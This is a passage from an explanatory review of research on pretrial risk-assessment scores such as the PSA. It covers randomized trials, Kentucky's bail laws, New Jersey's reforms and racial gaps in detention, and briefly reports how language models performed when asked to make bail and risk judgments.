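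This does not show that Dane County's judges rank defendants better than the PSA does. The rule recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, while judges working without it set bail for 25 percent. Most defendants cause no trouble, so a stricter rule will lead to more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues found that a tool beat 90 percent of judges in another city, but they compared the two at the same release rate. The Dane County comparison used the county's actual cutoff, and the same scores with a higher cutoff might have done better.

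The researchers then looked for the cases in which showing judges the PSA would help most. The best policy they found was to show it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales. This would have reduced mistakes about new arrests by only one percentage point.

### Language models as judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts used for the PSA to Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did in every group the researchers examined, and it did not clearly reduce mistaken releases. The researchers told the model to weigh the risk of needless jail against the risks of missed court and new crime, but they did not tell it how often people with a given record miss court or are arrested, or how much risk the county would accept.

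Newer studies have used other models, though not for bail. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, had experts and several language models assess invented offenders with a standard guide to violence risk. The models agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they consistently rated the risk higher. The models focused on past offenses, while the experts gave more credit for recent improvement. Because the offenders were invented, the study can't show whose ratings were more accurate.

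GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did better in a legal experiment. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had previously given to 31 federal judges. The model applied precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which had influenced the judges. But applying a rule to a written appeal is a different task from predicting what someone will do after an arrest. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are also old models, so neither result is a good guide to how a current one would handle bail.

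### The Utah trial

In June 2026, Imai and colleagues reported on 9,855 first arrests from the Utah trial, which covered four counties. A computer system randomly selected the defendants whose PSA the judge would see. The judges' online files held the charges and an officer's short sworn account of the arrest, and judges could also search for a criminal record.

Judges granted release on recognizance, the most lenient decision, in 924 cases (18.3 percent) without the PSA and 1,137 cases (23.6 percent) with it. The increase of about five percentage points, or nearly 30 percent in relative terms, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

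These figures describe what judges ordered, not how many people went home, so the effect on days in jail could be smaller or larger.

Imai and colleagues give rearrest rates over two years for each combination of decision and recommendation. Weighting those rates by the number of cases gives an overall rate of about 16.3 percent without the PSA and 17.1 percent with it. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the data are also compatible with a real increase of about two points. Utah's results therefore come closer than Dane County's to what supporters promised, which was more lenient decisions with no clear rise in crime, but they don't quite establish it.

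### The same tool, opposite directions

The two counties' rules each recommended release without money bail for about 65 percent of defendants. The following percentages, calculated from both trials, show that the judges who received this advice differed greatly.

| Share released on recognizance or a signature bond | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
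| All defendants | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Rule recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Rule did not recommend it | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

Judges in Dane County were more lenient than the PSA's recommendations, and judges in Utah were much harsher. In both places, decisions changed most where judges had disagreed with the recommendations most often. The PSA made some decisions harsher in Dane County, where signature bonds fell by eight points for people the rule classified as too risky, and some more lenient in Utah, where release rose by eight points for people it classified as safe.

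Before adopting a score, a county could estimate the likely direction of its effect on detention by applying the proposed rule to old cases and comparing the results with the judges' decisions. If judges already release more people than the rule would, showing them the score is unlikely to reduce detention and may increase it. The trials also suggest that the effect will be much smaller than the gap between the rule and the judges' past decisions. Utah judges who saw the PSA still set cash bail for more than 70 percent of the people it recommended releasing.

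Two trials aren't enough to show that judges everywhere react this way. Utah's judges decided from files that held little information, which may have made the PSA more useful to them than to commissioners who heard from lawyers. The Harvard group is also testing the PSA in other places, and its planned comparisons include whether bail changes conduct.

### Advice without new information

A printout contains both a forecast and a recommendation, and the trials tested them together. A change in Kentucky's law made it possible to separate their effects. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, before the state adopted the PSA. At the time, Kentucky used its own score, with up to 24 points. A pretrial officer telephoned the judge, described the case and said whether the defendant's risk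 was low, moderate or high.

A law that took effect in June 2011 set release without money bail as the recommendation for all defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk." The law did not change how officers calculated the score, and it set no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

This standard was demanding because about 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of all defendants without requiring money. The legislature set the cutoff at 14 points, while a cutoff of about 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

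Albright first compared changes for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now had a recommendation, with changes for high-risk defendants. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more in the low- and moderate-risk group, from a starting rate of 31 percent. It rose at every score below the cutoff.

A second comparison was limited to people close to the cutoff, who had nearly identical scores. Before the law, those just below the cutoff were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be released without money than those just above it, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high." Afterward the gap was 13.7 points. The 7.6-point increase should be the effect of the recommendation alone.

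The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which complicates the result because some may have ignored it before. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 81 percent of cases, which lowers the effect near the cutoff to 6.2 points. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates the increase for these marginal cases at 30 to 40 percent, down from almost 50 percent in the earlier version.

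Most judges already knew the risk level, so the information in the recommendation should explain little of its effect. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If someone they release commits a crime, judges who followed an official recommendation can point to the legislature instead of taking the blame themselves.

The results fit that account, but they don't show what judges were thinking. Some may have deferred to the legislature because they saw the new policy as legitimate, and having to give a reason made it slightly more trouble to require money bail. Whichever explanation is right, recommendations changed judges' decisions in a way that risk scores alone had not. The legislature could have attached the opposite recommendation to the same scores, which supports the view that policy matters more than prediction.

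### Judges who follow the advice more often

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who followed a tool's recommendations at different rates. When the tool recommended release, 15 percent of judges followed the advice less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time.

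The judges who followed the tool most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Recidivism rates did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the least compliant judges could release more people without harming public safety if they followed the tool more often.

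The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants less detention, but it is weaker evidence for scores than it looks. A judge who never reads the score and releases 80 percent of defendants will still comply with about 80 percent of its recommendations to release, so high compliance may just reflect leniency. The comparison suggests that lenient judges' extra releases did little harm, which would matter to a county whether or not it used a score. It doesn't show how much the score helped those judges choose whom to release.

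Compliant judges may also differ in other ways. Judges' ages, previous occupations and the areas they represented helped predict compliance. If defendants or services differ between areas, a strict judge who began to release more people might not get the same results as a judge who already does. The characteristics the researchers observed did not explain about half of the variation in compliance.

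### Why judges override

Judges depart from the tool partly because they weigh the same facts differently than it does. Anwar and colleagues found that judges who departed from the tool often penalized defendants more heavily for their criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. The PSA's limited use of the current charge makes this disagreement likely.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Sino Esthappan asked 27 judges in four large urban courts what they do when they are given a score. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and covered 44 percent of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings in those courts.

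Many of these judges doubted that the scores measured the right things. One routinely dismissed high scores that came from old records, giving the example of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack. She also thought the scores did not reflect the danger of certain guns, and Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because his gun had an extended magazine. Another judge worried that the local tool, which, unlike the PSA, drew on interviews, penalized people for being unemployed or not finishing school.

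Some overrides are hard to object to. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that people may want a judge to step in when the data contain errors or the case is unusual, and may also see a human decision as more legitimate than a formula's. But a judge with strong feelings about one kind of charge can describe any override as a response to an unusual case. Evidence on the outcomes of overrides suggests that judges are often wrong to trust their reasons for overriding the score.

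The judges' most vivid concern was being blamed. "Your worst nightmare is you let someone out on a lower bond," one said, and that person then hurts somebody. Judges in one county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that might appear in it the next day. Judges face no such pressure to release people. If a judge releases 100 low-risk people and three are arrested, those three may make the news, but if the judge jails all 100, nobody will ever identify the 97 who would not have been arrested.

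This imbalance explains why judges might override recommendations to release much more readily than recommendations to detain, but it doesn't explain why judges in Dane County often gave signature bonds when the rule recommended cash bail. Local habit seems to matter at least as much as a general fear of blame, since judges in Dane County released 75 percent of defendants and judges in Utah released 18 percent, although both faced the same kind of risk.

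Elections increase the pressure on judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterward. The additional detention did little for safety, since the rate of misconduct barely changed, but a county that tracked only how often judges agreed with its score would have recorded an improvement.

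Judges can also accept a forecast but think it is the wrong basis for the decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth predicts new crime, but many people also consider it a reason for mercy. The same conflict can arise at a bail hearing, because the PSA adds points for youth. Virginia's judges also used the scores less over time, so an early evaluation of a tool may overstate its lasting effect.

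### The fear of over-reliance

Some critics worry that judges will trust a score too much. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* describes how people who work with automated systems tend to become complacent and hand over responsibility to the system, even when it is biased.

Surveys can make judges look more deferential than they are. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and co-authors in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the tool's recommendations. But in Dane County, judges' decisions matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time when they hadn't seen it, and about three quarters of the time when they had. In Utah, judges departed from the recommendation in about half of cases.

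Judges may still rely on the score too much in particular cases. Several of the judges Esthappan interviewed found scores most useful when short of time. Hearings in those courts typically lasted about five minutes, and one judge described getting the reports as the clerk called the case. Another said that when he hadn't read the file, he would go straight to the number. A judge in that position can't notice when a high score comes from a 20-year-old conviction.

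Judges also cited scores when it suited them. Esthappan saw judges open hearings by saying that a validated assessment guided their decisions, then set it aside in difficult cases with phrases such as "despite the risk score." The article emphasizes judges' use of scores to justify harsh decisions, but one judge used them to explain to victims why a defendant would not be locked up, which is closer to the cover that Albright describes. The interviews show that judges use scores in both ways, but they can't show which is more common because they rely on 27 people describing their own conduct.

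If the evaluators are right that the scores in the Dane County trial sorted people poorly, some defendants who scored 5 for new arrest probably faced cash bail because of a poor measure of their risk.

Judges' accuracy may also depend on whether they see the score before or after forming their own view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Those who made up their minds before seeing a wrong assessment were more accurate than those who saw it first. Seeing a correct assessment first seemed to help in one experiment, but the benefit was not statistically significant in the second, larger one. A court could ask judges to record a provisional decision before they open the score. That would protect them from some of its errors and create a record of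 what the score changed, but few bail courts have time for this.

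## Did detention fall where scores were adopted?

The trials in Dane County and Utah changed only whether the judge saw a score. Courts that adopt a score permanently usually make several other changes at the same time, such as retraining judges, rewriting bail rules and starting to supervise people on release. New Jersey also changed how police charge people. Results for whole counties and states are therefore often larger than those of the trials, but their causes are harder to identify.

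Most evaluations compare detention before and after a start date. The better ones use an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and measures how far the actual rate departs from it. If a county's detention rate was 40 percent at the start date and had been falling by one percentage point a year, the trend alone would have brought it to 38 percent two years later. If the rate actually fell to 34 percent, the county could credit its reform with four points of the six-point drop. The method can't separate the effects of two changes that began in the same month.

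The rearrest rate among released people, which evaluations often report, can also mislead because it can hold steady while the number of people rearrested rises. If a court goes from releasing 700 of every 1,000 defendants to releasing 800, and police rearrest 20 percent of those released in both periods, the number rearrested rises from 140 to 160. A proper test has to count new arrests among all defendants, including those in jail.

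### Kentucky's law and its fading effect

Kentucky's 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson tracked the state's courts for several years after the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept (2020) reported, with the largest increase among people with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Kentucky had replaced its own score with the PSA in 2013, but the decline continued.

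The 13-point change is in what judges ordered. Stevenson found only a small increase in the number of people who left jail, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it. Even this small increase came with more missed court dates and new arrests.

Judges in rural counties relaxed bail more than judges elsewhere. Rural Kentucky is mostly white, so white defendants benefited more statewide, but Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention after accounting for regional trends.

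Kentucky's experience is some evidence against the view that policy matters more than prediction, because the law changed the default and judges still gradually returned to their earlier practices. But the default was weak, since judges could easily override it.

### New Jersey's package of reforms

New Jersey replaced most of its bail system on January 1, 2017. The state nearly stopped using cash bail, adopted the PSA with its own recommendation rule, began monitoring released defendants and set deadlines for bringing cases to trial. It also let judges hold defendants without bail at a prosecutor's request, which the law had previously allowed only for certain high-level offenses.

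Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, compared the reform's first year with the trend from January 2009 to June 2016. They left out the second half of 2016, when some counties were already trying parts of the new system. The research organization MDRC did the study with funding from Arnold Ventures, the PSA's funder. These are the results for July 2017, six months into the reform.

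| | Expected from the earlier trend | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 17,444 | 15,264 | −12.5% |
| Arrests on lesser charges | 10,076 | 7,409 | −26.5% |
| People booked into jail | 3,445 | 3,573 | +3.7% |
| Held 3 days or more | 2,743 | 2,303 | −16.0% |
| Held 10 days or more | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36.2% |
| Held 30 days or more | 1,106 | 744 | −32.8% |

The small rise in bookings could be due to chance. Bookings did not fall, because the new rules send everyone arrested on a warrant to jail until a first hearing. Under the old rules, some of them paid bail at the police station and went home. But far fewer people stayed in jail for long.

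The drop in arrests explains little of this. Most of the drop was in arrests for minor public-order offenses such as loitering, for which police usually issue a summons and let the person go. Arrests on serious charges did not fall. Arrests may also have fallen because Newark's police were cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches under an agreement with the federal government, but the pattern was similar when the researchers left out Newark's county.

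Several of the reforms shortened jail stays regardless of the defendant's score. Before 2017, people in jail waited an average of 5.7 days for a first hearing, where judges rarely changed the bail amount, so a defendant who couldn't raise $1,000 might have stayed in jail for weeks. Afterward they waited 1.2 days. Judges set cash bail as an initial condition of release only three times in 2017. Unless the prosecutor filed a motion for detention, the judge had to release the defendant, even if the score was high.

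The PSA could still have affected outcomes at several points. Police consulted it when choosing between a summons and a warrant, prosecutors received it before the first hearing, and judges used it to choose a level of monitoring. Anderson and colleagues estimated the effect of the whole package, so their figures don't isolate the score's contribution.

The rules for using the score also changed. Under the state attorney general's initial guidelines, police could seek a warrant for anyone who scored 4 or higher on either scale. In May 2017 the office lowered the cutoff to 3. People who scored 3 became more likely to spend a night in jail, although their estimated risk was the same as in April.

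### New Jersey's jails since then

New Jersey Courts' *Initial Release Decisions for Criminal Justice Reform Eligible Defendants* gives the number of people in county jails awaiting trial.

| Date | People awaiting trial in jail |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2015 | 9,235 |
| January 1, 2017 (reform begins) | 7,326 |
| June 30, 2019 | 4,997 |
| June 30, 2020 | 4,625 |
| October 31, 2022 | 7,275 |
| June 30, 2025 | 6,661 |

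Almost half of the fall in detention between the end of 2015 and the middle of 2019 came before the reform took effect. Some of that early drop was probably due to preparation, since courts spent late 2016 training staff and testing the new procedures. But judges in most of the state did not yet have PSA scores, so the scores can't explain much of the early drop.

By October 2022, the count had climbed nearly back to its level on the reform's first day. The pandemic had halted jury trials, and unfilled judgeships slowed the courts further. In a report on 2022 to 2024, New Jersey Courts tracked each year's defendants until the end of October of the following year. By then, courts had finished 78 percent of the 2017 cases but only 47 percent of the 2023 cases.

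A jail's population depends on how long people stay as well as how many arrive. If judges detain 100 people a month, the jail holds 600 of them when cases take six months and 1,000 when cases take ten, even though the judges are no stricter. The rebound therefore doesn't show that judges stopped following the PSA, but it does mean that adopting a score is not enough to keep a jail population down.

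The latest count is 9 percent below the level on the reform's first day and 28 percent below the level in December 2015. The drop in the number of people jailed because they couldn't post bail of $2,500 or less has lasted better. That number was more than 1,500 in 2012 and has stayed below 100 for five years. The state achieved this mainly by giving up cash bail, which can be done without measuring anyone's risk.

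The judiciary reported that released people were rearrested and appeared in court at virtually the same rates as before the reform, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. In each of the first three years, just under 14 percent of released defendants faced a new serious charge before their cases ended. The rate rose to about 20 percent for people charged from 2020 to 2022, then fell to 17.6 percent for those charged in 2023. These higher rates are weak evidence that release became more dangerous, because slower cases leave more time for a new arrest and the state has erased the records of many low-level cases, whose defendants were less likely to be rearrested.

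Local practice still varies widely. In the first half of 2025, Atlantic County detained 374 of its 2,366 defendants, while Hudson County detained 109 of 2,374. Both counties use the PSA under the same statewide law, but prosecutors sought detention for 80 percent of people arrested on warrants in Atlantic County and 23 percent in Hudson County. The two groups of defendants may have differed in risk, but a gap this wide suggests that prosecutors' choices have a large effect on detention.

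### Mecklenburg County's two hearings

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, adopted the PSA in June 2014. A magistrate makes the first release decision shortly after arrest, without a score. Anyone still in jail then goes before a judge, usually on the next business day, and that judge receives the PSA report. Evaluators could therefore look for changes at the magistrate's hearing, where the score was not used.

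Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in a separate volume of MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, studied 93,950 cases from 2012 through 2015. The table covers people arrested in December 2014, six months after the change.

| | Expected from the earlier trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Magistrate's hearing, no PSA** | | |
| Still in jail afterward | 73% | 57% |
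| Released on recognizance | 18% | 30% |
| **Judge's hearing with the PSA, domestic violence cases** | | |
| Cash bail | 54% | 51% |
| Released on recognizance | 36% | 39% |
| **Last decision in the case, all defendants** | | |
| Cash bail | 51% | 40% |
| Released on recognizance | 37% | 47% |

The largest change came from magistrates who had never seen a defendant's score. The county had trained magistrates and judges in release practices around the same time, and its leadership changed soon afterward.

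Because magistrates released more people, the defendants who reached a judge were no longer comparable with earlier ones. Domestic violence cases avoid this problem because state law leaves those release decisions to a judge. After judges got the PSA, their decisions in these cases stayed close to what the earlier trend predicted. But domestic violence cases are unusual, and the judges had already been using a different score since 2011, so this result is weak evidence of what happens when a court gets its first score.

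According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's summary, the evaluators suggested that the PSA sparked a change in culture. Redcross and colleagues wrote more cautiously that changes in policy or culture accompanying the PSA probably affected magistrates. Adopting a score may well prompt a county to rethink its use of bail, but a county could also train its magistrates without adopting a score.

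The reform had little effect on the size of the jail population. Most of the people it kept out of jail would have been there for only a day or two, so the average stay remained close to its trend. By 2017, the number of people in jail awaiting trial was approaching its earlier level, even though arrests had kept falling.

MDRC's overview says the county released more people with no increase in new charges. The estimates are less reassuring. Before their cases ended, 27.7 percent of defendants faced a new charge, compared with an expected 25.3 percent. Within a year of the arrest, 18.5 percent faced a new felony charge, compared with an expected 16.6 percent. The evaluators did not report statistical significance because they considered their predictions too uncertain, so the results are compatible with no change or a modest rise in crime. Missed court dates were close to the trend.

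### Cook, Lucas and Yakima counties

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research summarizes several simpler comparisons. In Cook County, James Austin and Wendy Naro-Ware (2020) studied people charged with felonies in the 15 months before and after changes in 2017, when the county adopted the PSA and began to require money up front less often. The release rate rose from 72 to 81 percent, which contributed to a drop of about 1,700 in the daily jail population. The share of people with no new arrest stayed at about 83 percent. If that share counts only people who were released, the number arrested again rose from about 122 to 138 per 1,000 people charged.

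Lucas County, Ohio, which includes Toledo, adopted the PSA in January 2015, and a report the next year gave favorable results. In 2021, Christopher Lowenkamp and two co-authors tried to reproduce them and couldn't. In their own comparison, missed court dates among released people fell from 30 to 24 percent and new arrests from 20 to 15 percent. But the release rate was lowest, at 70 percent, right after the PSA was adopted, and rose above 80 percent only toward the end of the next four years. If the score had caused the increase, at least part of it should have appeared sooner. By then the jail was also taking in about 1,600 fewer people a year, with fewer on minor charges and more on serious ones.

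In Yakima County, Washington, Claire Brooker (2017) found that the release rate rose from 53 to 73 percent after pretrial reforms, with no statistically significant change in public safety or court attendance. The study compared only 250 cases from each period, so it could easily have missed an increase of several percentage points in new arrests.

### A score that arrived overnight

Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, provides better evidence about scores than any of these places. It had no research-based score until January 14, 2013, when it began scoring about three-quarters of the people booked into its jail.

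Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked shortly before and shortly after that date. The county had not advertised the date, so people booked on January 13 should have been similar to those booked on January 15. They checked whether the number of bookings or the defendants' race, age, charges and criminal records changed abruptly at the cutoff, and found only slight differences that chance could explain.

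The county's tool came from Ohio and relied on an interview as well as court records. It counted employment, housing and drug abuse along with age, past jail stays and missed court dates. A pretrial officer used the answers to classify the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The officer often recommended release or detention, but a judge had to approve any release.

After the change, the share of defendants held for more than two days fell by 7 to 10 percent, and release without a financial bond rose by 4.5 to 7.5 percent. Poor defendants seem to have benefited most. The researchers counted new arrests among all defendants, whether or not they had been jailed, and could rule out a meaningful increase in arrests for violent crimes. They saw some signs of a small increase in arrests for nonviolent crimes, but these depended on the method they used.

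These results come closer to the supporters' claim than any other county's, but part of the claim remains untested because the researchers did not measure missed court dates. The method measures only what happened near the start date, so judges in Travis County could have returned to their old habits later, as Kentucky's did. Records of who received a non-financial bond were missing for about 11 percent of defendants, though the county thought these gaps were clerical oversights unrelated to the new policy.

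### Pooling the studies

Jodi Viljoen and co-authors (2019) combined 22 studies of risk tools, including tools for decisions after conviction. Where agencies adopted a tool, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower (pooled odds ratio 0.63).

An odds ratio of 0.63 means that detention falls by about 26 percent in a court that jails 40 of every 100 defendants and by about 32 percent in a court that jails 20, rather than by 37 percent in both. The odds are the number of people jailed divided by the number not jailed. In the first court, they start at 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 0.63 gives 0.42, or 42 people jailed for every 100 not jailed, which is about 30 of every 100 defendants. In the second court, the same calculation gives a fall from 20 to about 14 of every 100.

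Either reduction would be large, but Viljoen and co-authors rated the evidence as weak. A simple before-and-after study can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed, and averaging many such studies doesn't solve that problem. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded that tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

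### Release without asking a judge

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in a program that automatically released people on recognizance, without a judge's decision, if they had low risk scores and faced certain nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanor charges, such as shoplifting. Everyone else still went before a judge.

In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) compared changes for eligible people with those for ineligible people in the same county. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general shift in local attitudes to bail.

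Release on recognizance rose by 50 percentage points among eligible people, more than tripling. The share released within a day of arrest rose from 76 to about 90 percent, and total time in jail fell by about 42 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. New arrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The program's effects depended on which kind of bail order it replaced. Some eligible people would otherwise have received unsecured bail, owing money only if they missed court or were arrested again. Automatic release got them out sooner because they didn't have to wait for a judge, and it caused hardly any additional misconduct. Others would have had to pay before leaving. The program got 47 percent of this second group out within a day who would otherwise have stayed longer, typically because they couldn't quickly raise a few hundred dollars. But 12 percent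 of those in the group who would otherwise have come to court missed a date. Albright estimates that ending money bail for this group spared ten people a longer stay in jail for each additional person rearrested.

Automatic release therefore also had a downside, mainly more missed hearings. Albright calculates that the program prevented 26 days in jail for each additional person who missed court. A county could reasonably consider that tradeoff worthwhile, especially if it also sent text reminders.

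The program had a much larger effect on bail orders than the 2011 law, which left the final decision to judges, but its effect on the jail population was small. It reduced detention by about 223,000 hours a year, so Kentucky's jails held about 25 fewer people on an average day. Most people with minor charges and low scores were already getting out quickly, so a program limited to them couldn't reduce the jail population much.

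Albright's design measures the effect of the whole program, so it doesn't show what the score added. If Kentucky had released everyone whose charges qualified for the program, whatever their scores, it would have freed more people, but probably with more missed hearings and arrests per person released, since the program used the score to exclude higher-risk people.

### Reforms that don't rely on a score

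Illinois went further in 2023, when it became the first state to end money bail. Supporters of the law wanted firm rules because they had seen judges' discretion weaken earlier reforms. Albright quotes one description of the law as "bright-line rules" that take tools for jailing people away from judges. Kentucky's automatic program was also binding, but it depended on a risk score, while Illinois ended money bail for everyone regardless of score.

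In 2018, Philadelphia tried a weaker reform that did not use risk scores. The district attorney's office stopped seeking cash bail for many charges, but judges could still set it. Aurélie Ouss and Megan Stevenson (2023) found that release on recognizance rose by 11 percentage points among eligible defendants. Albright notes that cash bail fell by only 5 points and that the policy had little effect on detention or misconduct. Presumably, many of the defendants it helped would have been released anyway under other conditions.

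Connecticut's reform had a similar weakness. In 2017 the state ended cash bail for most misdemeanors, except in domestic violence cases or when a judge considered the defendant a serious flight risk or a danger. Researchers at the Vera Institute of Justice, which studies incarceration, found that little had changed nine years later, according to *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* (Whiting, 2026). The state held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month of 2016, about 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026. That is a decline of roughly 12 percent over ten years, but a reform meant to keep people out of jail when they can't afford bail should have reduced detention more.

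The researchers blame high bail and long stays. The median bail in Connecticut was $50,000, ten times the figure in other states they studied, and 62 percent of the people in jail before trial had been there for more than a month. A reform aimed at misdemeanors has little effect on this group. If a jail takes in 100 people a month on misdemeanor charges for three days each and 100 on felony charges for 42 days each, it holds about 10 people from the first group and 140 from the second on an average day. Releasing everyone in the first group would cut admissions in half but the jail population by only 7 percent.

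### How much credit the score deserves

New Jersey had the largest well-documented fall in long jail stays, but the score's effect is also hardest to separate from other causes there. Stays of ten days or more were 36 percent below the trend. In Travis County, the Ohio tool reduced detention by at most 10 percent. If the PSA had the same effect in New Jersey, it would account for at most a little over a quarter of the fall. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures use different lengths of stay and New Jersey also gave the score to police and prosecutors.

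The other evidence points to a smaller share. In Mecklenburg County, most of the change happened before anyone saw a score. The Dane County trial found no significant effect on days in jail, and the Utah results don't cover time in jail. In Kentucky, more than half of the early increase in release without bail was gone within five years. Giving judges a score as advice probably reduces detention by between zero and 10 percent, and the reduction may not last.

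Scores could also help indirectly, by giving officials the confidence to end cash bail. None of these evaluations can measure this effect, because that would require knowing whether New Jersey would have changed its law without the PSA. Illinois ended cash bail without making release depend on a score, but other states might be less willing to do so.

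## Did racial gaps narrow where scores were adopted?

Whether risk scores narrow racial gaps has to be tested in real courts separately from whether they reduce detention, because a county can release more people of every race while the racial gap in release rates grows. Researchers also measure racial gaps in several ways, and after the same reform one measure can show a narrower gap while another shows a wider one.

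| | Black defendants in jail | White defendants in jail | Gap in detention rates | Black share of the jail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 400 | 300 | 10 points | 57% |
| Both rates fall by half | 200 | 150 | 5 points | 57% |
| Both rates fall by ten points | 300 | 200 | 10 points | 60% |
| White defendants benefit more | 350 | 200 | 15 points | 64% |

Halving both groups' detention rates halves the gap in percentage points but leaves the racial make-up of the jail unchanged. If both rates fall by ten percentage points, the gap stays the same but the Black share of the jail population rises, because the higher rate falls by a smaller proportion. In the last row, fewer Black defendants are in jail than before the reform, but both measures of the gap are worse.

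### Overrides in Kentucky

Albright's study of Kentucky's 2011 law provides the most direct evidence on whether judges follow the same advice equally for Black and white defendants. The law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. About 84 percent of defendants were white and 16 percent Black.

Before the law, judges released low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races without money bail at similar rates. Afterward, they released white defendants in this group without money bail ten percentage points more often than Black defendants. Everyone in the group had the same recommendation, so judges overrode it ten points more often for Black defendants. High-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, showed no consistent racial gap before or after the law.

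Black defendants had higher scores on average, which might have explained some of the difference, so Albright also compared people with identical scores. After the law, when scores were low enough for the recommendation, judges consistently released white defendants without money bail more often than Black defendants with the same score. Before the law, the two groups' rates often overlapped, and at a few scores judges were more lenient toward Black defendants.

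With high-risk defendants as the comparison group, the law raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, a statistically significant difference of about eight points. These figures measure what judges ordered, not whether defendants stayed in jail. They come from the 2024 version of Albright's paper, and the 2025 revision no longer has a section on race.

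Albright found that individual judges following the advice for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones could account for only a small part of the racial difference in the law's effect. Judges in Kentucky work in particular counties. In more than half of the counties, under 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30 percent. When Albright compared Black and white defendants who had the same judge, the difference in the law's effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Comparing defendants within the same county gave a similar result.

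For example, suppose a rural county has 950 white and 50 Black defendants, and a city has 700 white and 300 Black defendants. Judges in both places release 30 percent of each group without money bail. After a new law, the rural judges release 50 percent of each group and the city judges release 35 percent. The combined release rate is now 44 percent for white defendants and 37 percent for Black defendants, although the judges in each place still release both groups at the same rate.

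Albright also examined 114 judges who decided nearly all the cases. When the Black share of a judge's defendants was ten percentage points higher than another judge's, the first judge's response to the recommendation was typically about four points smaller. This relationship stayed about as large when Albright accounted for other factors, including the judges' race, gender and experience, whether they had faced an opponent in the last election, and the local crime rate. But it lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. The data therefore can't distinguish a reaction to the race of local defendants from some other difference between urban and rural courts.

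Albright suspects that an official recommendation gives judges less protection from political blame in racially mixed places. That would fit research by Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller, who found that courts in the American South punish most severely where about 40 percent of defendants are Black. But Albright had no direct evidence of what judges feared. In earlier work on the same law, Stevenson also traced the uneven benefits to regional differences.

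Training judges to treat their own Black and white defendants alike would leave most of Kentucky's new gap in place, because most of it came from city judges changing less than rural judges. A binding rule, like the state's later automatic release program, would do more for the people it covers. About a quarter of the gap, or two percentage points, remained among defendants with the same judge, which could reflect unequal treatment by individual judges or chance.

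### The make-up of New Jersey's jails

In New Jersey, the state with the largest well-documented fall in long jail stays, the Black share of the jail population hardly changed. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, county jails held about 6,000 fewer people on October 3, 2018, than on the same day in 2012, including about 3,000 fewer Black people, 1,500 fewer white people and 1,300 fewer Hispanic people. Black people made up just over half of the reduction, which was about the same as their share of the jail population.

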